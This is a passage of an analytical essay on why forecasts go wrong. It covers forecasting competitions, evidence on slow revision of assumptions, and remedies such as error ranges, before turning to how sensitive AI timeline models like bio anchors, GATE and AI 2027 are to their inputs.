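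Forecasting with the latest value helps after a large shift but is less accurate than the old average when there has been no shift. If the yearly noise is independent with standard deviation σ and the average shifts by δ, the old average has an expected squared error of δ² + σ² after the shift. The latest value also contains noise, so its expected squared error is 2σ² with or without a shift, and it is more accurate than the old average only if δ is larger than σ. With noise of 5 and a shift of 20, the expected squared errors are 425 for the old average and 50 for the latest value. With no shift, they are 25 and 50.

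Many econometric models assume an equilibrium, such as a normal ratio of spending to income, and predict that the economy will move back towards it. If the equilibrium has shifted upwards, the models treat the rise as temporary and forecast a fall just as the data jump. South Korea's statisticians made much the same error by hand when they kept expecting births to recover.

A forecaster can remedy this without switching to a cruder model, by adding the model's latest error to its next forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction. In year 12 it means adding last year's shortfall of 19 to the old average of 100, which gives 119, the same as the latest-value rule. A fuller model would also keep its information about incomes or prices. Economists used to dismiss such corrections as cheating. Hendry and Clements defend them when a shift seems to have happened, but warn that using them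 all the time adds noise.

Simple methods won the competitions because they adapted quickly, and most adaptable methods happened to be simple. A straight line fitted to the whole history is as simple as any method in M1, but its forecasts stay wrong after a shift, much like those of the old average in the table. Demographers likewise had mixed results with simple extrapolation, which did best when its growth rate was current and the trend continued.

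Like Forecaster C's rule, the latest-value rule reduces the error by dropping an assumption: that the series will return to its old level. Competitions can show that choosing such a method is worthwhile, but not that method matters apart from its assumptions.

### What competitions leave out

No forecasting rule can adapt to a break that comes after the forecast. If a series has a 5% chance of breaking in any year, a one-year forecast has a 95% chance of avoiding a break, but a fifteen-year forecast has only a 46% chance. Someone who forecasts every month can adjust after a break, but a planner who commissioned a power station based on a fifteen-year forecast cannot reverse that decision.

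Most competitions test forecasts only a short way ahead. M1's longest horizons were six years for yearly series, eight quarters for quarterly ones and 18 months for monthly ones, and M5 and M6 used four-week horizons. The results may not hold over longer periods. Hendry and Clements cite a study of Norway's central bank in which crude extrapolation beat the bank's econometric model up to a year ahead, but the model won at three years. This agrees with the earlier reviews of long-range studies, in which econometric methods usually won.

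Entrants also had little chance to use knowledge of the subject. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* explains that M1 tested only extrapolation because the organisers had no data on causes. In M3 and M4, the organisers also withheld anything that would have let entrants identify a series and look up the outcome. Somebody forecasting an unnamed series cannot ask whether nearly every house already has an air conditioner, as California's energy planners did, or apply an outdated belief about fertility or nuclear power. The design therefore excludes the core assumptions that Ascher blamed for forecast errors, so the competitions cannot show whether a method helps to expose them.

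Even within their own range, the competitions' results depend on the choice of series and the measure of error. M1's organisers chose series by quota instead of at random, and found that rankings changed, sometimes considerably, with the measure. The statistician Paul Newbold objected in 1983 to using a single competition to settle such a complex issue, according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M1 competition*. There have now been several competitions, which partly addresses his objection, and the best methods have differed between them.

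A rule can also win a forecasting competition and still be useless for deciding policy. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, imagine a finance minister who sees a gloomy forecast from a purely statistical rule and responds with a major new policy. The rule contains no policy variables, so its forecast does not change in response to the policy. An econometric model may forecast less accurately after a structural break and still give a fair estimate of what a tax change would do. Hendry and Mizon suggest starting from the statistical forecast and adding the model's estimate of the policy's effect.

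For forecasts decades ahead, the early competitions are not sound evidence for Ascher, nor are the later ones sound evidence against him, though people sometimes cite them that way. The ties in M1 show that elaborate extrapolation added little to simple extrapolation, which is only part of his claim about method and has no bearing on his claim about assumptions. The gains in M4 and M5 refute any general rule that sophisticated methods are worthless, but they are small compared with the errors he was trying to explain. A gain as large as M4's would have cut Forecaster B's error from 90% to about 82%, whereas entering the true growth in income cut it to 31%.

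## Why outdated assumptions persist and what reduces them

A rule that repeats the latest value recovers from a shift within a year, but experts sometimes take a decade despite their knowledge of the subject. They are slow partly because they are trying to avoid the opposite mistake of treating noise as a lasting change. Until they can tell the two apart, they have to decide how much to revise their forecasts after each new figure.

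### How fast to revise

Suppose that after each year's data a forecaster moves the assumed growth rate part of the way towards the latest figure:

new assumption = old assumption + k × (latest figure − old assumption)

If k is 20%, each revision leaves 80% of the remaining error. Three revisions leave 51% (0.8³) of the original error, and ten leave 11%.

Suppose electricity use has been growing by 7% a year and then grows by only 2%. The table shows the growth rate assumed by a cautious forecaster, who closes 20% of the gap between assumed and actual growth each year, and by a quick one, who closes 80%. It covers two cases, one where growth stays at 2% and one where it returns to 7% after a single year.

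| After year | Growth stays at 2%: cautious | Growth stays at 2%: quick | One bad year: cautious | One bad year: quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 7.0% |

A lasting slowdown and a temporary one look the same after the first year, but a utility may have to decide then whether to build a power station. The cautious forecaster's fifteen-year forecast will be 78% too high if the slowdown lasts, and the quick forecaster's will be 44% too low if it doesn't.

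The best value of k depends on how much of the year-to-year movement is lasting. If the underlying level takes a random lasting step each year and temporary noise is added on top, the best k satisfies

k² / (1 − k) = variance of the lasting steps / variance of the noise

Closing 20% of the gap (a k of 20%) is best when the variance of the lasting steps is a twentieth of the noise's variance. When the two variances are equal, the best k is 62%, so someone who still uses 20% revises much too slowly.

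Breaks like the one in 1973 are rare and large, so no fixed k suits them. It makes sense to adjust a forecast only a little after one odd year and faster as odd years accumulate. American utilities did roughly this with their forecasts of electricity demand, which grew 2.0% a year from 1973 to 1983. They closed about 15% of the gap between their forecasts and that rate each year from 1977 to 1979, and about a quarter of it each year from then until 1983.

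Learning a long-run trend can take far longer than that, even for a forecaster who makes no reasoning errors. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (*Learning About the Long Run*, 2021) simulated forecasters who did not know how the economy worked and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. (This is not the Farmer who studied technology costs.) The simulated forecasters used American data from the early postwar years onwards to predict interest rates and economic growth, and their forecasts had the same kinds of persistent error as real forecasts.

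Forecasters can learn little from quarterly movements in interest rates about where rates will be in twenty years. In 1951 the simulated forecasters thought it unlikely that rates would drift far from their usual level and stay there. This was reasonable because the United States had been on a gold or silver standard almost continuously since its founding. Rates then rose and fell over several decades by far more than anyone had experienced. In further simulations, Farmer and colleagues set the true process themselves, and after 70 years the forecasters had still not come close to learning it.

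Farmer and colleagues show that perfectly rational people could have made these errors, but not that the actual forecasters reasoned this way. The result also depends on the forecasters' initial beliefs. They under-reacted to news when they began by believing that movements in interest rates were less lasting than they really were, and over-reacted when they began with the opposite belief. The explanation also doesn't work for patterns that repeat regularly, such as the seasons, because the same forecasters would learn them quickly. It suits core assumptions about long-run growth or fertility much better, because a forecaster sees only a few long-run changes in a career.

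### A test for slow revision

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a way to measure how slowly forecasters revise. It requires at least two successive forecasts for the same date. The investigator averages the forecasts of a whole panel and fits the line

outcome − current forecast = a + b × (current forecast − previous forecast)

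If forecasters use all the available news immediately, their revisions don't predict their remaining errors, and the slope b is zero. A positive slope means that they usually revise their forecasts too little, whether up or down.

For American inflation the slope was about 1.2. Suppose the panel raises its average forecast from 2.0% to 2.5%. Leaving out the constant a, inflation will on average come in 0.6 points (1.2 × 0.5) above the new forecast, at 3.1%. The panel raised its forecast by 0.5 points when it needed to raise it by 1.1, so it moved about 45% of the way.

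The same conversion works for any positive slope. Let w be the weight that forecasters leave on their old forecast, so that

current forecast = w × previous forecast + (1 − w) × fully informed forecast

The remaining error then averages w times the original gap, and the revision is (1 − w) times that gap. The slope b is the remaining error divided by the revision, so b = w / (1 − w) and w = b / (1 + b). A slope of 1.2 gives w = 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55.

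A weight of 0.55 each quarter would leave only 9% of the gap after a year. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), implies somewhat slower revision. They found that the average forecast error took between six months and a year to halve after a shock to the economy, which is equivalent to closing between 16% and 29% of the gap each quarter. On either estimate, professional forecasters absorb most of the news within a year or two. Delays this short can't explain why the US Department of Transportation projected nearly the same growth in driving for more than a decade.

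The test can also miss assumption drag. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied it to 22 series of American forecasts made about a year ahead, the longest running from 1968 to 2016. Forecasts of the interest rate on ten-year government bonds were too high by almost half a percentage point on average from the early 1990s onwards. They attribute this to forecasters adjusting only partly to a long decline in rates. Yet the slope for these forecasts was almost exactly zero. The constant *a* absorbs any error that stays the same from year to year, so a panel that always expects rates to return to an earlier level can pass the test.

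### Over-reaction by individuals

The slope for a panel's average forecast can be positive even when its members revise too much. Bordalo and colleagues found a positive slope for the average forecast in 17 of the 22 series. For individual forecasters, the slope was negative in 14 of the 22, which means that people who raised their forecasts had usually raised them too much. The main exceptions were unemployment and short-term interest rates, where individuals also under-reacted.

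Both results can hold at once because forecasters see different evidence. Suppose inflation is about to rise by 1 point, and each forecaster has a noisy private signal of the rise. The signals average 1 point but vary widely, so each forecaster should raise their forecast by 40% of their signal. Instead, they all raise it by 60%. A forecaster whose signal shows a 2-point rise raises the forecast by 1.2 points when 0.8 would have been right on average, which is an over-reaction. But the panel's average forecast rises by only 0.6 points, less than the 1-point rise in inflation, because nobody has reacted to what the others saw.

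A planner who relies on the average of several experts may therefore get a forecast that lags behind events, even though each expert overreacts to news. Inattention doesn't seem to cause the lag. Bordalo and colleagues found that only about 5% of forecasters left their inflation forecast unchanged from one quarter to the next, whereas 55% would have had to ignore the news each quarter for inattention to explain the weight of 0.55.

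Researchers dispute the finding about individuals. Random slips in a forecast can produce a negative slope on their own, because a number that is too high by accident appears as both a large upward revision and an overestimate. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against this by comparing revisions at one horizon with errors at another, and still found over-reaction. But the economist Jeff Fuhrer examined individual answers in three surveys, covering American consumers and American and European professional forecasters, and concluded that people significantly under-react to new information.

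The results also vary with the forecast horizon. Bordalo and colleagues cite studies in which stock analysts under-reacted to news about a company's earnings in the next year but over-reacted to news about its long-term growth. The over-reaction to long-term news appeared even in the analysts' average forecast. Long-range forecasts therefore don't always show drag, and a planner can't assume that every one should be moved further in the direction of its latest revision.

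Even a clear pattern in past errors may be of little practical use. Farmer and colleagues point to a study by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma in which adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its predictions of new data worse. A researcher with forty years of outcomes can see that forecasters were slow, but someone working in the middle of those years might not have been able to use that pattern to forecast better.

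### Experiments on detecting change

We can't tell from economic records how people should have revised their assumptions, because nobody knows how likely a change was. Psychologists avoid this problem by setting the odds themselves. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), a computer drew balls from a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, it could switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Participants knew what was in each bin and how likely a switch was, and after every ball they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

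Suppose the first two balls are both blue. If the bins are 60% red and 60% blue, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%, the correct probability of a switch is only 17%. If the bins are 90% red and 90% blue and the chance of a switch is 20%, it is 97%. Someone who answers 60% both times over-reacts in the first setting and under-reacts in the second. (Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, use the same example but give 92% for the second setting, which is the correct figure for a 10% chance of a switch.)

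Participants adjusted to the setting, but not enough. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people give too much weight to the latest signals and too little to the process that produces them. They are most likely to over-react when change is rare and the signals are noisy, and most likely to under-react when change is common and the signals are precise. In the updating rule, their value of k varies too little between settings.

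Other researchers have found the same pattern in different tasks, including forecasting a series of numbers and setting prices. It also appeared in a brain-imaging study with the same main title, *Detecting Regime Shifts*.

Participants in the original experiment faced a new setting in every round, so they had little chance to learn. Li and colleagues therefore kept each of 240 students in a single setting for 20 rounds and told them after each round when the switch had happened. The bias weakened only slightly. Students improved significantly in some settings with precise signals and not at all in others. This is discouraging for long-range forecasters, who may wait ten years to find out whether a single forecast was right.

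System neglect fits some of the forecasting record. Danish traffic had grown for decades before the oil crises, and a few years of decline were a noisy guide to its future. The theory predicts over-reaction in those conditions. American fertility changed direction twice within a generation, and birth registrations are precise, so the theory predicts the slow revision that the Census Bureau showed. But cases are easy to sort this way afterwards. Real forecasters may also have a good reason to neglect the chance of a switch, since nobody can tell them what it is.

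Two examples from Massey and Wu show how similar the two mistakes can look to the people making them. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chip makers investing in an X-ray manufacturing method and moved considerable resources to it, but the industry never switched.

### Institutional causes

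Forecasting offices add their own delays to those of individual judgement. One cause is that they borrow inputs from other sources, a practice Ascher blamed for much of the drag he saw. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the two most common explanations for inaccurate road forecasts were trip generation (the number of journeys people in an area make) and land use. Trip estimates rely on traffic counts and population data that are often old and incomplete, and land-use forecasts rely on official plans that often differ from what people build.

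A delay that is harmless in one office can grow when other forecasters borrow its figures. Suppose a demographer closes 20% of the gap to the true trend each year. An economist uses the demographer's figure but suspects that each change in it may be noise, so also moves only 20% of the way toward it each year. A road planner does the same with the economist's figure. The demographer's error halves in about three years, the economist's in seven and the planner's in eleven. All three are equally cautious, but the planner's figure lags most because the other two have already smoothed the numbers behind it.

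Slow production has a similar effect. An office that corrects 20% of its remaining error in each edition needs about three years to halve the error if it publishes every year, and about twelve if it publishes every four years. Large projects may also finalize their inputs years before they report, as the IIASA energy study did.

The evidence on pressure to agree with other forecasters is mixed. According to Bordalo and colleagues, Fuhrer found that people whose forecasts were above the panel's average tended to lower them next time. This could be conformity, but it could also be sensible learning, since the average contains information that no single member has. Some incentives encourage disagreement. In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, entrants do better by exaggerating whatever they alone believe.

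A comparison of two surveys suggests that reputation matters little, at least for short-term interest rates. The Survey of Professional Forecasters keeps its members anonymous, while the Blue Chip survey publishes their names. If forecasters revised slowly because they feared looking inconsistent, the named panel should be slower. For the three-month Treasury rate, the slope for the average forecast was nearly the same in both surveys, at 0.64 in the named one and 0.60 in the anonymous one.

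The evidence is stronger for the influence of sponsors' interests, though they explain why forecasts are biased better than why assumptions are updated late. In rail forecasts, planners often adjust the expected pattern of journeys to fit national or city policies for promoting rail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that forecasters struggle to get realistic figures accepted when those figures contradict such a policy. Overestimates can lead to wasted capacity. Forecasters for Bangkok's Skytrain predicted 2.5 times the traffic it attracted, and the city ended up with platforms too long for its trains and a garage full of idle carriages.

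Users can also keep an old assumption by ignoring the forecast that contradicts it. *Standards and Practices for Forecasting* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a study of hospitals that commissioned independent forecasts of how many beds they would need. Administrators who had not agreed beforehand how they would use the results ignored forecasts they didn't like.

### Error ranges built from past errors

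The best-tested remedy for outdated assumptions is to put a range around the current projection, based on the errors of earlier editions at each horizon, while leaving the projection itself unchanged. If an agency's ten-year projections of electricity sales have typically missed by 8%, and its new projection is 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours, the outcome should fall between about 3,700 and 4,300 roughly two times in three.

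Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested ranges based on past errors for 18 quantities in EIA's annual outlooks. They measured the spread of errors up to 2002, used it to build ranges around the projections published from 2003 to 2014, and compared these with EIA's own alternative scenarios. Ranges scored better if they were narrow and the outcome fell near their centre. A bell curve based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities.

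This is a measured gain, but the sample is small. Only about thirty editions existed, and the same recession and shale gas boom affected many of the later ones. A bell curve may also understate the chance of very large errors.

Kaack and colleagues also tried to correct the projections themselves by subtracting the typical past error. This made the projections less accurate for most quantities. EIA underestimated electricity growth in the 1990s and overestimated it after 2000, so a correction based on the 1990s errors would have raised later forecasts that were already too high. A bias is safer to correct when its cause is known and likely to last. EIA's overestimates of energy use per dollar of output may qualify, since they come partly from leaving out future laws.

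For 10 of the 18 quantities, a forecast of no change from the last known value was more accurate than EIA's projection. Kaack and colleagues point out that the period happened to suit such a forecast because several trends flattened, but the comparison is still a useful check. If an agency's projections are less accurate than a no-change forecast for several editions in a row, the agency should ask which of its growth assumptions is responsible.

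Ranges based on past errors tend to be somewhat too narrow. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* tested two versions of these ranges on deaths in 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. Ranges meant to contain 95% of annual outcomes contained 91% in one version and 86% in the other. Those years were also calm, and no range built from errors made before 2020 could have allowed properly for the pandemic. Similarly, energy planners could not have foreseen the 1973 oil crisis from the forecast errors of the 1960s.

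The method gives users a fairer idea of how wrong an outdated assumption may be, but it does not replace the assumption or make the forecast more accurate. An office with a long record of slow revision automatically gets a wide range.

### Starting from similar cases

In reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend for transport projects, the planner identifies a group of similar past projects, establishes how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. The group has to be large enough to show a pattern, but its projects must be similar enough to the new one to be relevant. Suppose a city's consultants forecast 100,000 passengers a day for its first metro line. Traffic on past rail projects averaged 51% below forecast, so the planner would start from about 49,000 and adjust it only for a good reason.

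The best-known illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked on a new school curriculum in Israel. Members of his team privately estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. When asked how long comparable groups had taken, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years.

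The same expert had given an optimistic estimate minutes earlier, so the knowledge was available but nobody had thought to use it. But this is only one story, and people retell it because its ending supports the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the method has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting, and cite psychological research in which people answered simple questions better after thinking about similar cases. However, they had found no genuine use of the method in the travel forecasts they had reviewed, so they had no results from their own field to report.

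In his handbook, Armstrong lists 139 principles of forecasting and rates the evidence for each. He rates using data from similar cases as received wisdom, which means that the vast majority of experts agree with it but it has little empirical support. He finds strong evidence for breaking a problem into parts, as California's energy planners did when they counted air conditioners. He rates keeping forecasts independent of politics as common sense. When he presented early versions of the list to practitioners and academics, they agreed with most of the principles but said that few people followed them.

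Reference class forecasting should work better against optimism than against drag. It relies on a distribution of past results, so it assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that assumption can go out of date like any other. It would help more if planners applied it to the assumptions behind a forecast instead of to the project. A utility in 1970 could have asked how often growth of 7% a year had lasted for another fifteen years in other countries and industries. Such questions are harder to answer for a new technology because, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede, suitable precedents are scarce.

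The method also can't help when the sponsor doesn't want an accurate forecast. A promoter who expects officials to halve every passenger forecast can double the next one. For such cases, Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose outside review, publication of forecasts and an end to national grants that a city can spend only on rail. They don't test these measures, but they do mention preliminary results for 19 newer American rail projects, of which 68% attracted less than four-fifths of the forecast traffic, compared with 84% in their own sample. With so few projects, chance could easily explain the difference.

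### Deciding in advance when to drop an assumption

Forecasters could also list their core assumptions and state, before the data arrive, what would make them abandon each one. A written condition should make it harder to dismiss each bad year as an exception. The benefit has not been measured, but the hospital study gives some indirect support because administrators who had not committed in advance ignored unwelcome results.

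Choosing the condition involves the same trade-off as choosing k. Suppose a utility assumes growth of 7% a year, and actual growth varies independently each year around its trend with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The utility wants to know within three years whether the trend has fallen to 2%.

| Condition for dropping the 7% assumption | Drops it wrongly if the trend is still 7% | Keeps it wrongly if the trend is now 2% |
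|---|---|---|
| Growth below 4% in each of three years | 1% | 67% |
| Three-year average below 4.5% | 14% | 14% |

The first condition sounds strict but would usually leave the old assumption in place. The second catches most real changes but also produces more false alarms. A utility that could cheaply delay building a power station would probably prefer the second, because a false alarm would cost it little.

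Frequent updating has more evidence behind it, but that evidence is easy to misread. In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for events such as an election result and can change them until the question closes. The most accurate entrants tend to be among those who update often. But their advantage may come partly from forecasting closer to the event, as with the newer forecasts in Ascher's comparison. Careful people may also both update more and judge better. A cleaner test would randomly assign entrants to update weekly or monthly and compare their forecasts on days when both groups had just revised.

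An office can estimate the benefit of revising its assumptions more often. If each revision removes 20% of the remaining error, four revisions a year leave 41% of the original error after twelve months, while one leaves 80%. But quarterly figures are noisier than annual ones, so an office that revises quarterly should usually correct a smaller share each time, and the real gain will be smaller.

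## How assumptions determine the results of AI timeline models

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. It bases them on an AI timeline model, a quantitative model that estimates when AI will reach a given level of ability. The main dates such models predict are still in the future, so nobody can yet rerun the models with the inputs that came true. Researchers can still change the inputs to see how strongly the results depend on them, but this doesn't show which inputs are wrong. Ascher's evidence is decades older than these models, so applying his conclusion to them is an inference.

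### Gap and rate of growth

A modeller has to decide how capable AI is now, how capable it must become and how fast it is improving. Many modellers measure capability by effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system multiplied by the gains from better software. If new algorithms achieve the same result with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips.

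Suppose AI needs a million times more effective compute than it has now, a gap of six powers of ten. If effective compute grows roughly threefold a year (half a power of ten), the gap closes in 12 years, and if it grows tenfold a year, the gap closes in 6. Misjudging the requirement by a factor of ten moves the date by two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

Other modellers use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Going from one hour to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings (2^7.4 ≈ 167). That is 52 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and 30 months if it doubles every four.

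Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, 7.4 doublings would take 51, 45 and 33 months. A forecaster who extrapolates from 2025 alone therefore gets a date a year and a half earlier than one who uses the whole record, even with the same method and data source.

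Both examples assume a constant rate. Much of the disagreement between AI timeline models is about how the rate will change. AI that helps with AI research could raise it, and shortages of money, chips or data could lower it.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it might take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology, or anchors. These included the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up and the computation evolution performed in producing that brain. She gave each anchor a weight and projected how much effective compute developers would be able to afford each year. Her median estimate for when they could afford enough was 2050.

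Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of the weight across the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. When she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were not well established. Later modellers who borrowed her estimate used a central value of 10^36.5 operations and a range from 10^33 to 10^41. At the growth rates in the first example, that range alone corresponds to a difference of 8 to 16 years.

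Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the anchors provide almost no information about AI. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs, and that the computation AI needs depends on ideas nobody has had yet. He cited earlier failures of the same approach, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction, based on the brain's processing speed, that human-level AI would arrive by 2010.

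Holden Karnofsky had called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*. He responded to the objection by saying the forecast was better read as a loose upper bound. He argued that brute force will probably be enough by the time developers can afford that much computation, and that better ideas could only bring the date forward. This answers part of the objection, because a bound doesn't require AI to work like a brain. But the bound still depends on how fast spending and efficiency grow, which has nothing to do with biology.

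### Davidson's model and GATE

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His main input was the gap in effective compute between those two points. His model also included a feedback loop in which AI automates more of the research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster and allows AI to automate more. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his result as about three years.

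Epoch AI, a research institute, wrote the model's code. In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the institute reports running the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, trying a more aggressive computing requirement and analysing which inputs mattered most.

Later updates to the inputs of Davidson's model moved its forecast by roughly a decade, although its equations stayed the same. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With those inputs updated, the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

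Epoch AI's own model, *GATE* (2025), adds the wider economy. Its first part turns investment into effective compute, its second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and its third turns automation into economic output, some of which pays for more computing. The second part matters most for dates. Let T be the effective compute needed to automate every task, and suppose new automation begins g powers of ten below T. If AI can already do a share f₀ of tasks, then for a system trained with effective compute C between those two points

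share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − (log T − g)] / g

where the logarithms are to base 10. With GATE's default f₀ of 10% and a gap g of six, AI automates 55% of tasks once effective compute is three powers of ten below T. Epoch AI identifies the gap as the main influence on how fast automation proceeds.

The default for T is Cotra's 10^36.5. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, or 10^25.7. The table shows how long it would take to reach T from there at a constant growth rate.

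| Computing required (T) | Half a power of ten a year | One power of ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 15 years | 7 years |
| 10^36.5 | 22 years | 11 years |
| 10^41 | 31 years | 15 years |

GATE calculates the growth rate instead of fixing it, so these are not its own results. With its default inputs, full automation arrives in 2034. But the table shows that GATE's detailed modeling of saving, investment and wages relies on one estimate that is uncertain by eight orders of magnitude.

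Epoch AI based GATE's maximum possible gain in software efficiency on rough arguments, whereas some of the model's other inputs, such as world output and the price of chips, are measured. Three arguments pointed to maximum gains of about 10, 12 and 4 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI chose a value near the lowest and called the parameter highly speculative.

GATE also assumes that a planner with perfect foresight chooses how much to invest. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that with the default inputs this planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Actual investment in computing is $200 billion a year in the model's starting data. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted another default result, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Ascher's objection to optimisation models applies here, because real investors are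 uncertain and cannot coordinate like a single planner. Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's outputs as precise predictions.

Users can switch on three additions that make GATE more realistic: investors who are unsure whether AI will work, research benefits that investors can't capture, and workers who can't easily change jobs. These additions slow growth but don't change the main conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that with all three, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation.

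### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the scenario's first milestone, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

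The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two methods. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The more complex one first forecasts when AI will match the best human on a set of research tasks lasting up to eight hours. It then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work, allowing for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

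Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch each entered their own inputs into the more complex model. Its median date was 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The table gives their middle estimates of each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
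| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger and more complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch was the most optimistic about longer tasks, for which forecasters can use METR's measurements. Its later date comes from the gaps with much weaker data. For work without feedback, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges and got a range of 0.8 to 45 months. Forecasters had nothing to measure for "anything else". Ascher found that forecasters choose their core assumptions largely independently of their method, and here three sets of people used the same method and reached dates five years apart.

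The forecasters also considered factors outside the model. After allowing for these, Lifland forecast 2030. FutureSearch's forecasters explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

### The shape of the growth curve

In the simpler model, the assumption about how doubling times change matters even more than the size of the gap. Lifland gave a 45% chance that time horizons would keep doubling at a constant rate, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and 10% that each would take 10% more.

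Readers can work out the effect of this choice by hand. The starting horizon was 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and the middle estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tests, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. He set it this high because the tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, and because the people METR timed were often unfamiliar with the code. The table excludes any speed-up from AI doing research and the allowance for cost and speed.

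| Horizon required | Doublings | Each 10% faster | Constant rate | Each 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 28 months | 42 months | 64 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

With a required time horizon of ten years, changing only the shape of the curve moves the date by eleven years. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the required horizon hardly matters. The doubling times (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 and so on) never add up to more than 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever level the forecaster requires. This helps explain why Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 from this model even though Lifland's required horizon was about 80 times longer.

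A critic writing as titotal argued in 2025 that the assumed curve was driving the result and had too little evidence behind it. The forecast also depends little on the data about AI's current ability. If AI could do only 15-second tasks in March 2025 instead of 15-minute ones, the superexponential version would still reach ten-year tasks in 41 months, only four months later than it otherwise would.

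Lifland and Jurkovic had two reasons for expecting faster doublings. METR's data showed a doubling time of 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, compared with seven months over the whole period, though from few data points. The step from one-month to two-month tasks also seems smaller, at least for people, than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland responded to the problem with the starting point by arguing that anyone who assumes a much weaker AI should also lower the chance of superexponential growth. In May 2025 he changed the model so that this chance starts lower and rises with the time horizon, which moved the simpler model's median five months later.

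The authors also accepted some of titotal's criticisms. They withdrew a third argument for superexponential growth, which relied on a shrinking delay between companies finishing an AI model and releasing it, and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the typical path of their forecasting model.

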